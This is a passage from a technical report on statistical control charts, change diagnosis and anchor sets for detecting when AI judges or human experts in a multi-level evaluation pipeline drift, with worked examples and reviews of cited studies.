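In the language of betting, the overseers add one new unit of imaginary money before each audit and bet everything they have. If $L_t$ is the multiplier for audit $t$, as in the last section, their total wealth is

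$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts version. In the CUSUM version,

$$M_t = L_t \max(M_{t-1},\, 1),$$

the overseers drop their old stake and start with a new unit whenever they have less than one left. Its logarithm behaves like the CUSUM score.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. After $t$ audits the overseers have put in $t$ units. If the level is still sound, the game doesn't favour them, so at any stopping time $\tau$ their expected wealth is at most the expected number of units they put in. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector by this property, $E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$. If the overseers stop when their wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, then

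$$E[\tau] \;\ge\; E[M_\tau] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

They set the threshold at 2,780, without simulation, to get an average of at least 2,780 audits between false alarms. This minimum holds even if the disagreement rate varies from audit to audit and the audits depend on each other, as long as each audit's chance of a disagreement, given the earlier ones, is at most 11%.

This simplicity makes the CUSUM version slower to detect a change. A threshold of 2,780 corresponds to 52 points on the hand-kept chart instead of 31, so detecting a rate of 22% would take about 142 audits instead of 77. The Shiryaev–Roberts version is much less conservative. With independent audits at exactly 11%, its average run length would be between 2,780 and about 6,000, depending on how far the wealth overshoots the threshold.

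If the overseers don't know how large a change to expect, they can average several e-detectors designed for different rates, and the average is also an e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), which reviews the method, says the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between acceptable and unacceptable rates.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on basketball results. They looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' average winning margin, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The detector signalled in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

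E-detectors use the building blocks of anytime-valid tests to provide the classical run-length guarantee. They don't bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and they don't correct a wrong baseline. If the baseline assumes that a level's rate is at most 11% but the true rate was 14% all along, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Control charts on AI evaluators

Researchers and toolmakers have begun to apply these ideas to AI evaluation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring deployed models as a change-detection problem, with a baseline distribution, an alarm time and a threshold that controls false alarms. The open-source tool glide-py combines weekly AI verdicts with a few human labels. Its guide, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, warns against relying on a fresh confidence interval every week and offers an anytime-valid monitor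 instead.

Li tracked the gap between an AI judge's scores and human labels over a rolling window and ran a z-test at 5% significance after every new score, without correcting for repeated testing. On streams where nothing changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with chatbot answers and 67% of runs with summaries. He calls this method the industry's default practice but doesn't report a survey of what companies do.

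The most detailed account of a working system is Netflix's *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which describes AI judges that check short texts explaining why a film or series was recommended. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, and the majority label counts as the truth. The sample covers explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. Kong and colleagues then score the judge and every rater against the majority. If the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, the system raises an alert, and the developers retune the judge.

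This resembles a Shewhart chart whose limit adapts to difficulty. When a week's sample is hard, the raters disagree more, so the standard deviation grows and the limit on the judge loosens. The method needs no risk model. But a standard deviation based on three raters is very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the judge, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. And because each week is tested separately, a small lasting decline could go unnoticed, as on a p-chart.

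The judge stayed within its limits in every weekly sample of a five-week trial, so the alarm has not yet been tested on a real failure in service. But reviewers found problems that the agreement measures missed. Some explanations met every required criterion but still read as confusing. Others compared stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When this kind of problem recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the raters' guidelines and retuned the judges to match.

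## Tracing an alarm to its source

The control chart for chapters, level 3, could signal because the chapter judges have become worse, the section assessments they rely on have become worse, the AI system has started to write harder chapters, or the experts have become stricter. The chart only counts disagreements, so the overseers need other tests to find the cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
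|---|---|---|
| Worse judgments at level 3 | Judge the same chapters again with inputs that experts have corrected | Most of the errors remain |
| Worse inputs from below | Same test, plus a look at the section audits | Most of the errors disappear, and section errors have risen too |
| Harder chapters | Compare old and new chapters of similar difficulty | Rates within each group are unchanged |
| Changed experts | Let experts judge old chapters again, blind | Their verdicts have shifted in one direction |

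### How one fault sets off alarms at every level above it

Experts who audit from the original sources also count errors that come from lower levels. In the earlier model, every level has a 5% local error rate, and an error has an 80% chance of passing up. In this example, the paragraph judges get worse, which raises the local error rate at level 1 to 15%, and nothing else changes.

| Level | Total error before | Total error after | Rise in points | Audits until the chart signals |
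|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | False alarms only |
| 1 | 8.8% | 18.4% | 9.6 | About 80 |
| 2 | 11.7% | 19.0% | 7.3 | About 140 |
| 3 | 13.9% | 19.4% | 5.5 | About 220 |
| 4 | 15.6% | 19.8% | 4.2 | About 330 |

The last column assumes that experts make no mistakes and that each level has a CUSUM designed for exactly the rise that will occur there, with a false alarm every 2,780 audits. At 50 audits a month per level, all four CUSUMs would typically signal within seven months. The overseers would then have alarms at four levels, although the judges at three of them work as well as before.

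The first level to signal may not be the source of the fault, because the order of the signals depends on how often the experts audit each level as well as on the size of the rise there. In this example the first signal would usually come from the source, since the rise is largest at level 1 and shrinks at higher levels. But with 20 paragraph audits and 50 section audits a month, the section chart would typically signal after about three months and the paragraph chart after about four.

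### Judging the same items again with corrected inputs

An experiment is the most direct way to separate local from inherited error. The overseers draw 100 recent chapters at random, and experts correct the section assessments that the chapter judges received. Two judges who have not seen the chapter then judge it under the same instructions, one with the corrected assessments and the other with the originals. The judgments based on the original assessments are needed for comparison because a verdict can change when somebody repeats the judgment, and because judges may be more careful during a test.

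With the original inputs, about 19% of chapter verdicts are wrong if the fault is at level 1, and about 23% are wrong if the fault is a rise in local error from 5% to 15% at level 3. These rates are too close to tell apart with 100 chapters. With corrected inputs, the rates would be 5% and 15%. If the overseers blame the chapter judges whenever at least 10 of the 100 corrected verdicts are wrong, they will wrongly blame the judges about 3% of the time when the fault is at level 1, and wrongly clear them about 6% of the time when it is at level 3.

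If most of the errors disappear, the overseers repeat the experiment one level down, and continue until they reach a level where correcting the inputs leaves most of the errors in place. That level contains the fault. If the fault is at level 1, for example, correcting the paragraph assessments would fix most of the wrong section verdicts, but correcting the sentence checks would not fix most of the paragraph errors.

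The experiment takes a lot of work, since 100 chapters contain 15,000 sentences. A smaller version uses only chapters that the judges got wrong. In the model, corrected inputs would repair about 74% of the errors if the fault is at level 1 and 35% if it is at level 3. The group with the original inputs matters even more in this version, because verdicts selected for being wrong will tend to improve on a second attempt even with the same inputs.

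The case for these experiments is based on argument, as they have not been tested in trials with recursive evaluations. The experts' corrections can give the chapter judge the answer. For example, if an expert writes that a section "undermines the chapter's main claim", the judge has little left to assess. The corrections should therefore have the same format and level of detail as the assistant's assessments.

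### What the lower-level audits can rule out

Before running an experiment, the overseers can look at audits they already have. Suppose chapter errors rose by 8 percentage points. If each chapter verdict depended on a single section assessment, and the chapter level had a local error rate of 5%, section errors would have to rise by at least 8.4 points to explain this, even if every section error made the chapter verdict wrong. Section audits that excluded such a rise would rule out the lower levels as the source.

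But a chapter has five sections, and a mistake about any of them might make the verdict on the chapter wrong. In the worst case, a rise in section errors from 12% to 13.7% would be enough to cause the alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small, the overseers would need about 6,000 section audits before the change and another 6,000 after it. Lower-level audits can therefore provide good evidence that the inputs are at fault, but they will rarely rule the inputs out.

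### Harder tasks

As with the paragraphs in the last section, disagreement can rise because more chapters are technical. To check for this, the overseers calculate what the overall rate would be with the new disagreement rate for each kind of chapter but the old mix of chapters. Suppose experts now disagree with 15% of the verdicts on ordinary chapters and 35% on technical ones, and the share of chapters that are technical has risen from 30% to 70%. The overall rate is now 29%, but with the old mix it would be 21%. If the overall rate was 21% before, the whole rise comes from the change in mix.

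A risk-adjusted chart makes this correction in advance. But it needs measures of difficulty that the overseers chose before the alarm, because anyone who searches through enough characteristics of the new chapters will eventually find one that seems to explain the rise.

Finding that harder tasks caused an alarm doesn't make the verdicts any more reliable. If the error rate on the chapters the system now produces exceeds the tolerance, the overseers still can't rely on level 3. They have learned only that replacing the chapter judges is unlikely to help.

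### Changed experts

Experts can change their standards without noticing. They may become stricter after they discover an embarrassing mistake, or more lenient as they get used to the AI system's style. A new expert may also bring a different standard. Duplicate audits don't reveal a change in standards if all the current experts have changed in the same way.

The overseers can test for it by mixing old chapters into the ordinary audits. They draw the old chapters at random, remove anything that reveals their age, and supply the same sources as the first time. The experts see neither the assisted verdict nor the earlier expert verdict. Experts who remember a chapter should pass it to a colleague.

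The direction of the changes can show whether the experts' standard has shifted. If experts judged 100 old chapters again and reversed 24 of the earlier verdicts, that number would not be unusual, because second experts disagreed with first experts on 25.5% of the items at the upper two levels. But if 18 of the reversals went from sound to unsound and only 6 the other way, the standard has probably become stricter. With an unchanged standard, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

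In this example, experts call 12 more chapters in 100 unsound than they used to. This change alone could raise disagreement with the assisted judges by up to 12 points, more than the 8-point rise above. The overseers then have to decide which standard they want. If the new one is better, they should keep it, rebuild the baseline and perhaps retrain the judges. Like the corrected-input experiment, blind rejudging is a proposal for recursive evaluation and has not yet been shown to work there.

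### Cause-selecting charts in manufacturing

Factories have long had to deal with faults that carry over from one machine to the next. A part that leaves one machine slightly bent will still be out of shape after the next, even if that machine works perfectly. Saleh, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods*, trace the solution back to Mandel's *regression chart* of 1969. Mandel wanted to monitor the hours workers needed to sort mail, which depend on the volume of mail. So he predicted the hours from the volume and charted only the difference between the actual and predicted hours.

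*Cause-selecting charts*, which Zhang introduced in the 1980s, work in the same way and are useful for production in stages. The quality after one stage predicts the quality after the next, and the chart for the later stage shows only what the prediction leaves unexplained. In the notation of this report, with $X_k$ equal to 1 for a wrong verdict at level $k$ and 0 for a right one, the charted value is

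$$r_k = X_k - E[X_k \mid X_{k-1}].$$

In the model, a section verdict is wrong 5% of the time if its input is sound and 81% of the time if its input is wrong. When the paragraph judges get worse, more sections have wrong inputs, but these two percentages stay the same. The average of $r_2$ therefore stays at zero and the section chart does not signal, while the paragraph chart does.

The method requires linked audits, in which the expert who audits a section also judges the paragraph assessments that went into that section's assessment. Separate random samples don't provide this information, because in a report with 20 equally long sections, a random paragraph belongs to the audited section only 5% of the time.

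The experts' mistakes also weaken the adjustment. Suppose they judge sections perfectly but err on 5% of the paragraph assessments. Some of the inputs they call wrong are then sound, and this share falls when real errors become more common. After the fault at level 1, the section error rate on inputs that experts call wrong rises from 54% to 67%, although the section judges haven't changed. By my calculation, the adjustment removes only about 60% of the 7.3-point rise at level 2. The rest looks like a fault at level 2, so it is worth having a second expert check the inputs.

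Saleh and colleagues warn against a newer family of charts that uses related measurements in a similar way but assumes that their average never changes. One of the standard formulas estimates the average quality as

$$\hat\mu_Y = \bar y + \beta(\mu_X - \bar x),$$

where $\bar y$ is the observed quality, $\bar x$ the observed average of the related measurement, $\mu_X$ its supposedly constant average, and $\beta$ the strength of the relationship. If the related average does change, the chart can raise more false alarms or miss a genuine change. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.76. Putting in the error rates after the fault gives 19.0 + 0.76 × (8.8 − 18.4), or 11.7%, which is exactly the old error rate for sections. This result is useful for finding the source, since the section judges really are as good as before. It would be a serious mistake to use it to decide whether to rely on their verdicts,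 19% of which are now wrong. The overseers therefore need a chart of total error beside the adjusted one, and a chart for the inputs as well.

### Following all stages of care together

In medicine, Ayad and Sibanda model a sequence of outcomes together. Their example is childbirth, with four complications in order: a long first stage of labour, a long second stage, a severe tear, and heavy bleeding. Each complication has its own logistic regression, whose predictors include the relevant earlier complications, risk factors such as the baby's position, and staff decisions such as the use of instruments. They estimate from a Bristol maternity unit's data that a severe tear multiplies the odds of heavy bleeding by about 3.6.

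The chart monitors all the regression coefficients together. After each birth, it measures how far the outcomes depart from the model's predictions, combines this with earlier departures in an exponentially weighted average, and signals if the combined departure is too large.

In a recursive evaluation, a higher intercept at level 3 would mean that chapter judges make more mistakes of their own, a stronger effect of section errors would mean that they catch fewer inherited ones, and the risk factors would account for difficulty. But the signal doesn't show which coefficient changed. Ayad and Sibanda expect an investigation of the stages to follow. They note that the mathematics allows groups of coefficients to be monitored separately, so the overseers could run one chart per level.

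The evidence so far comes from simulations, in which detection was slow. Even with a false alarm every 200 births, the chart took about 125 births to signal when the chance of a severe tear doubled. Some results also look unstable. The average delay was 22 births when the effect of tears on bleeding tripled, but 97.5 when it quadrupled. A larger change should be easier to detect, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

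### Detecting a change and naming the stream

Statisticians call the combined task of detecting a change and identifying its type *sequential change diagnosis*. A procedure has two parts. The *stopping time* $T$ is the moment of the alarm, and the decision $D$ is the stream, here a level, to which the overseers attribute the change. If level $i$ really changes after time $\nu$, the probability of naming the wrong level is

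$$P_{\nu,i}(D \ne i \mid T > \nu).$$

The condition $T > \nu$ excludes false alarms before the change. A good procedure keeps this probability low for every possible $\nu$, rarely raises false alarms, and detects the change quickly.

The simplest procedure is the *min-CuSum*. The overseers run one CUSUM per level with the same limit $b$, stop when any score reaches the limit, and name that level. Warner and Fellouris (2023), in *Worst-Case Misidentification Control in Sequential Change Diagnosis using the min-CuSum*, analysed how often this names the wrong stream. For $K$ independent streams of which exactly one changes, they proved that the probability is at most

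$$(K-1)\left(1+\max_i \frac{1}{I_i}\right) b\,e^{-b}\,\big(1+\phi(b)\big),$$

where $I_i$ is the average gain per observation in the score of stream $i$ after it changes, and $\phi(b)$ is a correction that vanishes as $b$ grows. The average time to a false alarm is at least $e^b/K$. Their simulations with three streams agreed with the theory. Wrong identifications were more common when the change came after 20 observations than when it came at the start, but waiting until 100 made almost no further difference.

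Suppose the five levels were independent, each with a baseline of 11% and a possible rise to 22%. A round is one audit at each level. To guarantee an average of at least 2,780 rounds between false alarms, the overseers need a limit of about 9.5. The main part of the bound is then about 6%, and detection takes about 175 rounds. The hand-kept chart's limit of 31 points is about 4.7 on this scale. At that limit, the main part of the bound is above 100%, so it gives no useful assurance, though mistakes may be much rarer than the bound allows.

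### Why linked levels break the guarantee

Warner and Fellouris's proof uses independence in two places. Before the change, the absence of an alarm in one stream must give no information about the scores in the others. After the change, the unaffected streams must behave as before, so that their scores keep falling back to zero.

Recursive evaluation violates the second requirement. After the fault at level 1, the paragraph score rises by an average of about 0.045 per audit, but the section score also rises, by about 0.022. Both will eventually reach the limit, and the section score may reach it first by chance or because experts audit more sections. The first requirement is also doubtful, since audits at different levels can share experts and reports.

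The overseers could instead run one score per possible fault, based on the error rates that fault would produce at all five levels. A fault at level 1 would produce the rises in the table above. A local error rate of 15% at level 2 would leave levels 0 and 1 unchanged and bring total error to about 21% at levels 2 to 4. If the fault is at level 1, the score for level 1 rises by 0.085 per round, but the score for level 2 also rises, by 0.038. Warner and Fellouris's general theorem doesn't cover candidates this similar. In their simulation with changes in two of three streams, the rule more often wrongly identified the second stream alone than a pair that included the unchanged stream.

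If audits at different levels are otherwise independent, the calculation also implies that about 95% of the evidence that distinguishes these two faults comes from audits at level 1. After an alarm at several levels, the experts should therefore focus on the lowest level that might be at fault, since more audits of whole reports would hardly help.

Other procedures compare the candidates before naming one. But Warner and Fellouris (2022), in *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum*, show that data from before the change can bias the comparison. In the example, sound audits fit a fault at level 2 better than a fault at level 1, because they show no rise at level 1. A comparison that included 500 rounds of sound audits would give level 2 a lead of about 8.4, which would take about 180 rounds after the change to overcome. To avoid this, Warner and Fellouris restart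 each comparison at an estimate of when the change occurred.

Two papers relax other assumptions. *Minimax and pointwise sequential changepoint detection and identification for general stochastic models* (Pergamenchtchikov, Tartakovsky and Spivak, 2021) allows observations within a stream to depend on earlier ones, and applies its method to the spread of COVID-19 in Italy. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (Chen, Moushegian and colleagues, 2025) adapts the min-CuSum to data such as video, where the usual likelihoods are too hard to compute. Both methods still require independent streams and a change in only one of them.

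### Anchor sets and the Who Drifted experiments

Another approach is to hold part of the system fixed, so that a change there can have only one cause. *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint by Li from June 2026, applies this to an AI product that a strong AI judge scores continuously. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. To tell which, Li adds an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items and their human labels, and has the current judge rescore the items at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels changes, the judge must have changed.

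One monitor tracks the product. A cheap judge scores every item, the strong judge scores a random 30% of them, and an e-process for each topic and criterion tests whether quality has fallen. A second family of e-processes tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchor items. If the judge gives an anchor the score $y$ and its human label is $h$, both between 0 and 1, the charted value is $(y-h+1)/2$, and the e-processes test whether its average has risen above or fallen below the baseline.

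A *guard-window rule* combines the two alarms. Let $\tau_{\text{sys}}$ be the time of the product alarm, $\tau_{\text{anc}}$ the time of the anchor alarm and $W$ the width of the window. The verdict is "judge" if the anchors signal and

$$\tau_{\text{anc}} \le \tau_{\text{sys}} + W,$$

which includes cases with no product alarm at all. It is "system" if the product alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within $W$ items, and "none" if neither signals. The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can set off the product alarm first. A wider window delays the verdict "system", but when the judge hasn't changed, the chance of wrongly blaming it stays at or below the chosen 10%.

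Li tested the method on two datasets, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers with human ratings on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries with ratings on four. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change after the 300th, and each condition had 60 runs. Li used the same settings for both datasets.

The first real judge change was a switch from one version of Google's Gemini to another, which raised average scores on eight of the nine criteria. With 200 anchors and one anchor scored at every fifth position, the method detected the switch in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. The typical delay was about 500 items (100 anchor scores) on HelpSteer2 and 555 items (111 anchor scores) on TL;DR. With 50 anchors and one scored at every twentieth position, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It never attributed an alarm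 to the product, but this was partly guaranteed, because a more lenient judge can't trigger a monitor that detects only falling scores.

The second change gave the same model a stricter prompt. This is a better test because it lowers the scores. Half of the 120 runs per dataset also contained a real decline in the product.

| Guard window | Wrongly blamed on the product, HelpSteer2 | Wrongly blamed on the product, TL;DR |
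|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The results were better on TL;DR because the prompt shifted scores more there, so the anchors signalled sooner. Li reports 240 of 240 for TL;DR in the text, but the results table contains 120 runs. Runs in which both the judge and the product changed also count as successes if the verdict is "judge", so the method misses a real decline in the product in those cases. Li chose this deliberately, arguing that nobody should trust a product alarm from a judge that has changed.

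With too few anchors, the method usually attributed a change in the judge to the product. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used a window of 50 items. With 200 anchors, one at every fifth position, the method made this mistake in none of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 6 of 120 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors, one at every twentieth position, it did so in 98 and 112 runs, respectively. The product monitor had detected the effects of the changed judge about 300 items before the anchors did. A more powerful product monitor makes this problem worse, so overseers who use one also have to use more anchors.

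Li also applied two conventional methods to the same anchor scores: the rolling z-test from the last section and the Page–Hinkley test, which is related to the CUSUM. He set the Page–Hinkley test's limit using 60 separate streams without a change.

| Method | False alarms | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% | 97% and 100% |
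| Rolling z-test | 75% and 67% | 73% and 83% | 73% and 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% | 65% and 100% |

Each cell gives the figure for HelpSteer2 first, then TL;DR. The 97% for the version change doesn't quite match the 60 of 60 reported elsewhere in the paper. The z-test's detections also overstate how well it works, since 16 of its 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 and 10 on TL;DR came before the change.

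These results are strong for one kind of problem, but they cover only two real changes to judges from one model family, and the study has no recursive levels. The 60 runs reuse the same items and changes in different random streams, so they show how reliably the method detects those two changes, not how well it would detect others. The anchor e-processes also combine all topics, so a change limited to a small topic would be harder to detect.

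### One anchor set per level

The following extension to recursive evaluation is an inference from Li's design. At each level, the overseers would keep a set of anchor items with fixed expert labels and have the current judges assess them again. At level 3, each anchor item would be a chapter together with the section assessments that its judge received.

They could use these anchors with the section assessments frozen, so that only a change in the chapter judges can affect the results. They could also have the current assistants assess the same sections again, in which case a change anywhere from level 0 to level 3 can affect the results. If the results change only with the new assessments, that points to a level below the chapter judges. If neither result changes but ordinary audits show more disagreement, harder chapters or changed experts are the more likely explanations.

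For yes-or-no verdicts, the overseers should also run an e-process on the disagreement rate at each level. Li tracks the average signed gap, which shows whether a judge has become stricter or more lenient. But this average stays the same if a judge goes from wrongly accepting 5% of all items and wrongly rejecting another 5% to making each error on 15% of items. With five levels, the additional e-processes bring the total to 15, instead of the ten that Li used on HelpSteer2, and raise the threshold from 100 to 150.

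The method is also harder to use with human judges. Li's baseline was exact because he had stored the original judge's scores, but people's verdicts vary from one occasion to the next, so the overseers would need repeated judgments to estimate a baseline. A chapter judge may also recognize an anchor and repeat her earlier verdict. The method is therefore best suited to levels where a trained model gives the verdicts. Even there, the developers must keep the anchors out of the training data, or the judges may do well on the anchors while getting worse on everything else.

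Expert labels are the largest cost. At the top level, 200 anchors would require experts to check 120,000 sentences against their sources. A smaller set would be cheaper, but Li's results with 50 anchors and infrequent scoring suggest that overseers using one could miss modest changes or blame the wrong part of the system.

The labels also become outdated. If experts adopt a stricter standard for what makes a chapter sound, an unchanged judge will still match the old labels but disagree more with current audits. If the developers then retrain the judge to the new standard, the anchors will trigger an alarm even though the judge has improved. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically but doesn't say how often. Experts could relabel them during the blind rejudging of old items and use the same verdicts to measure how much their standard has changed.
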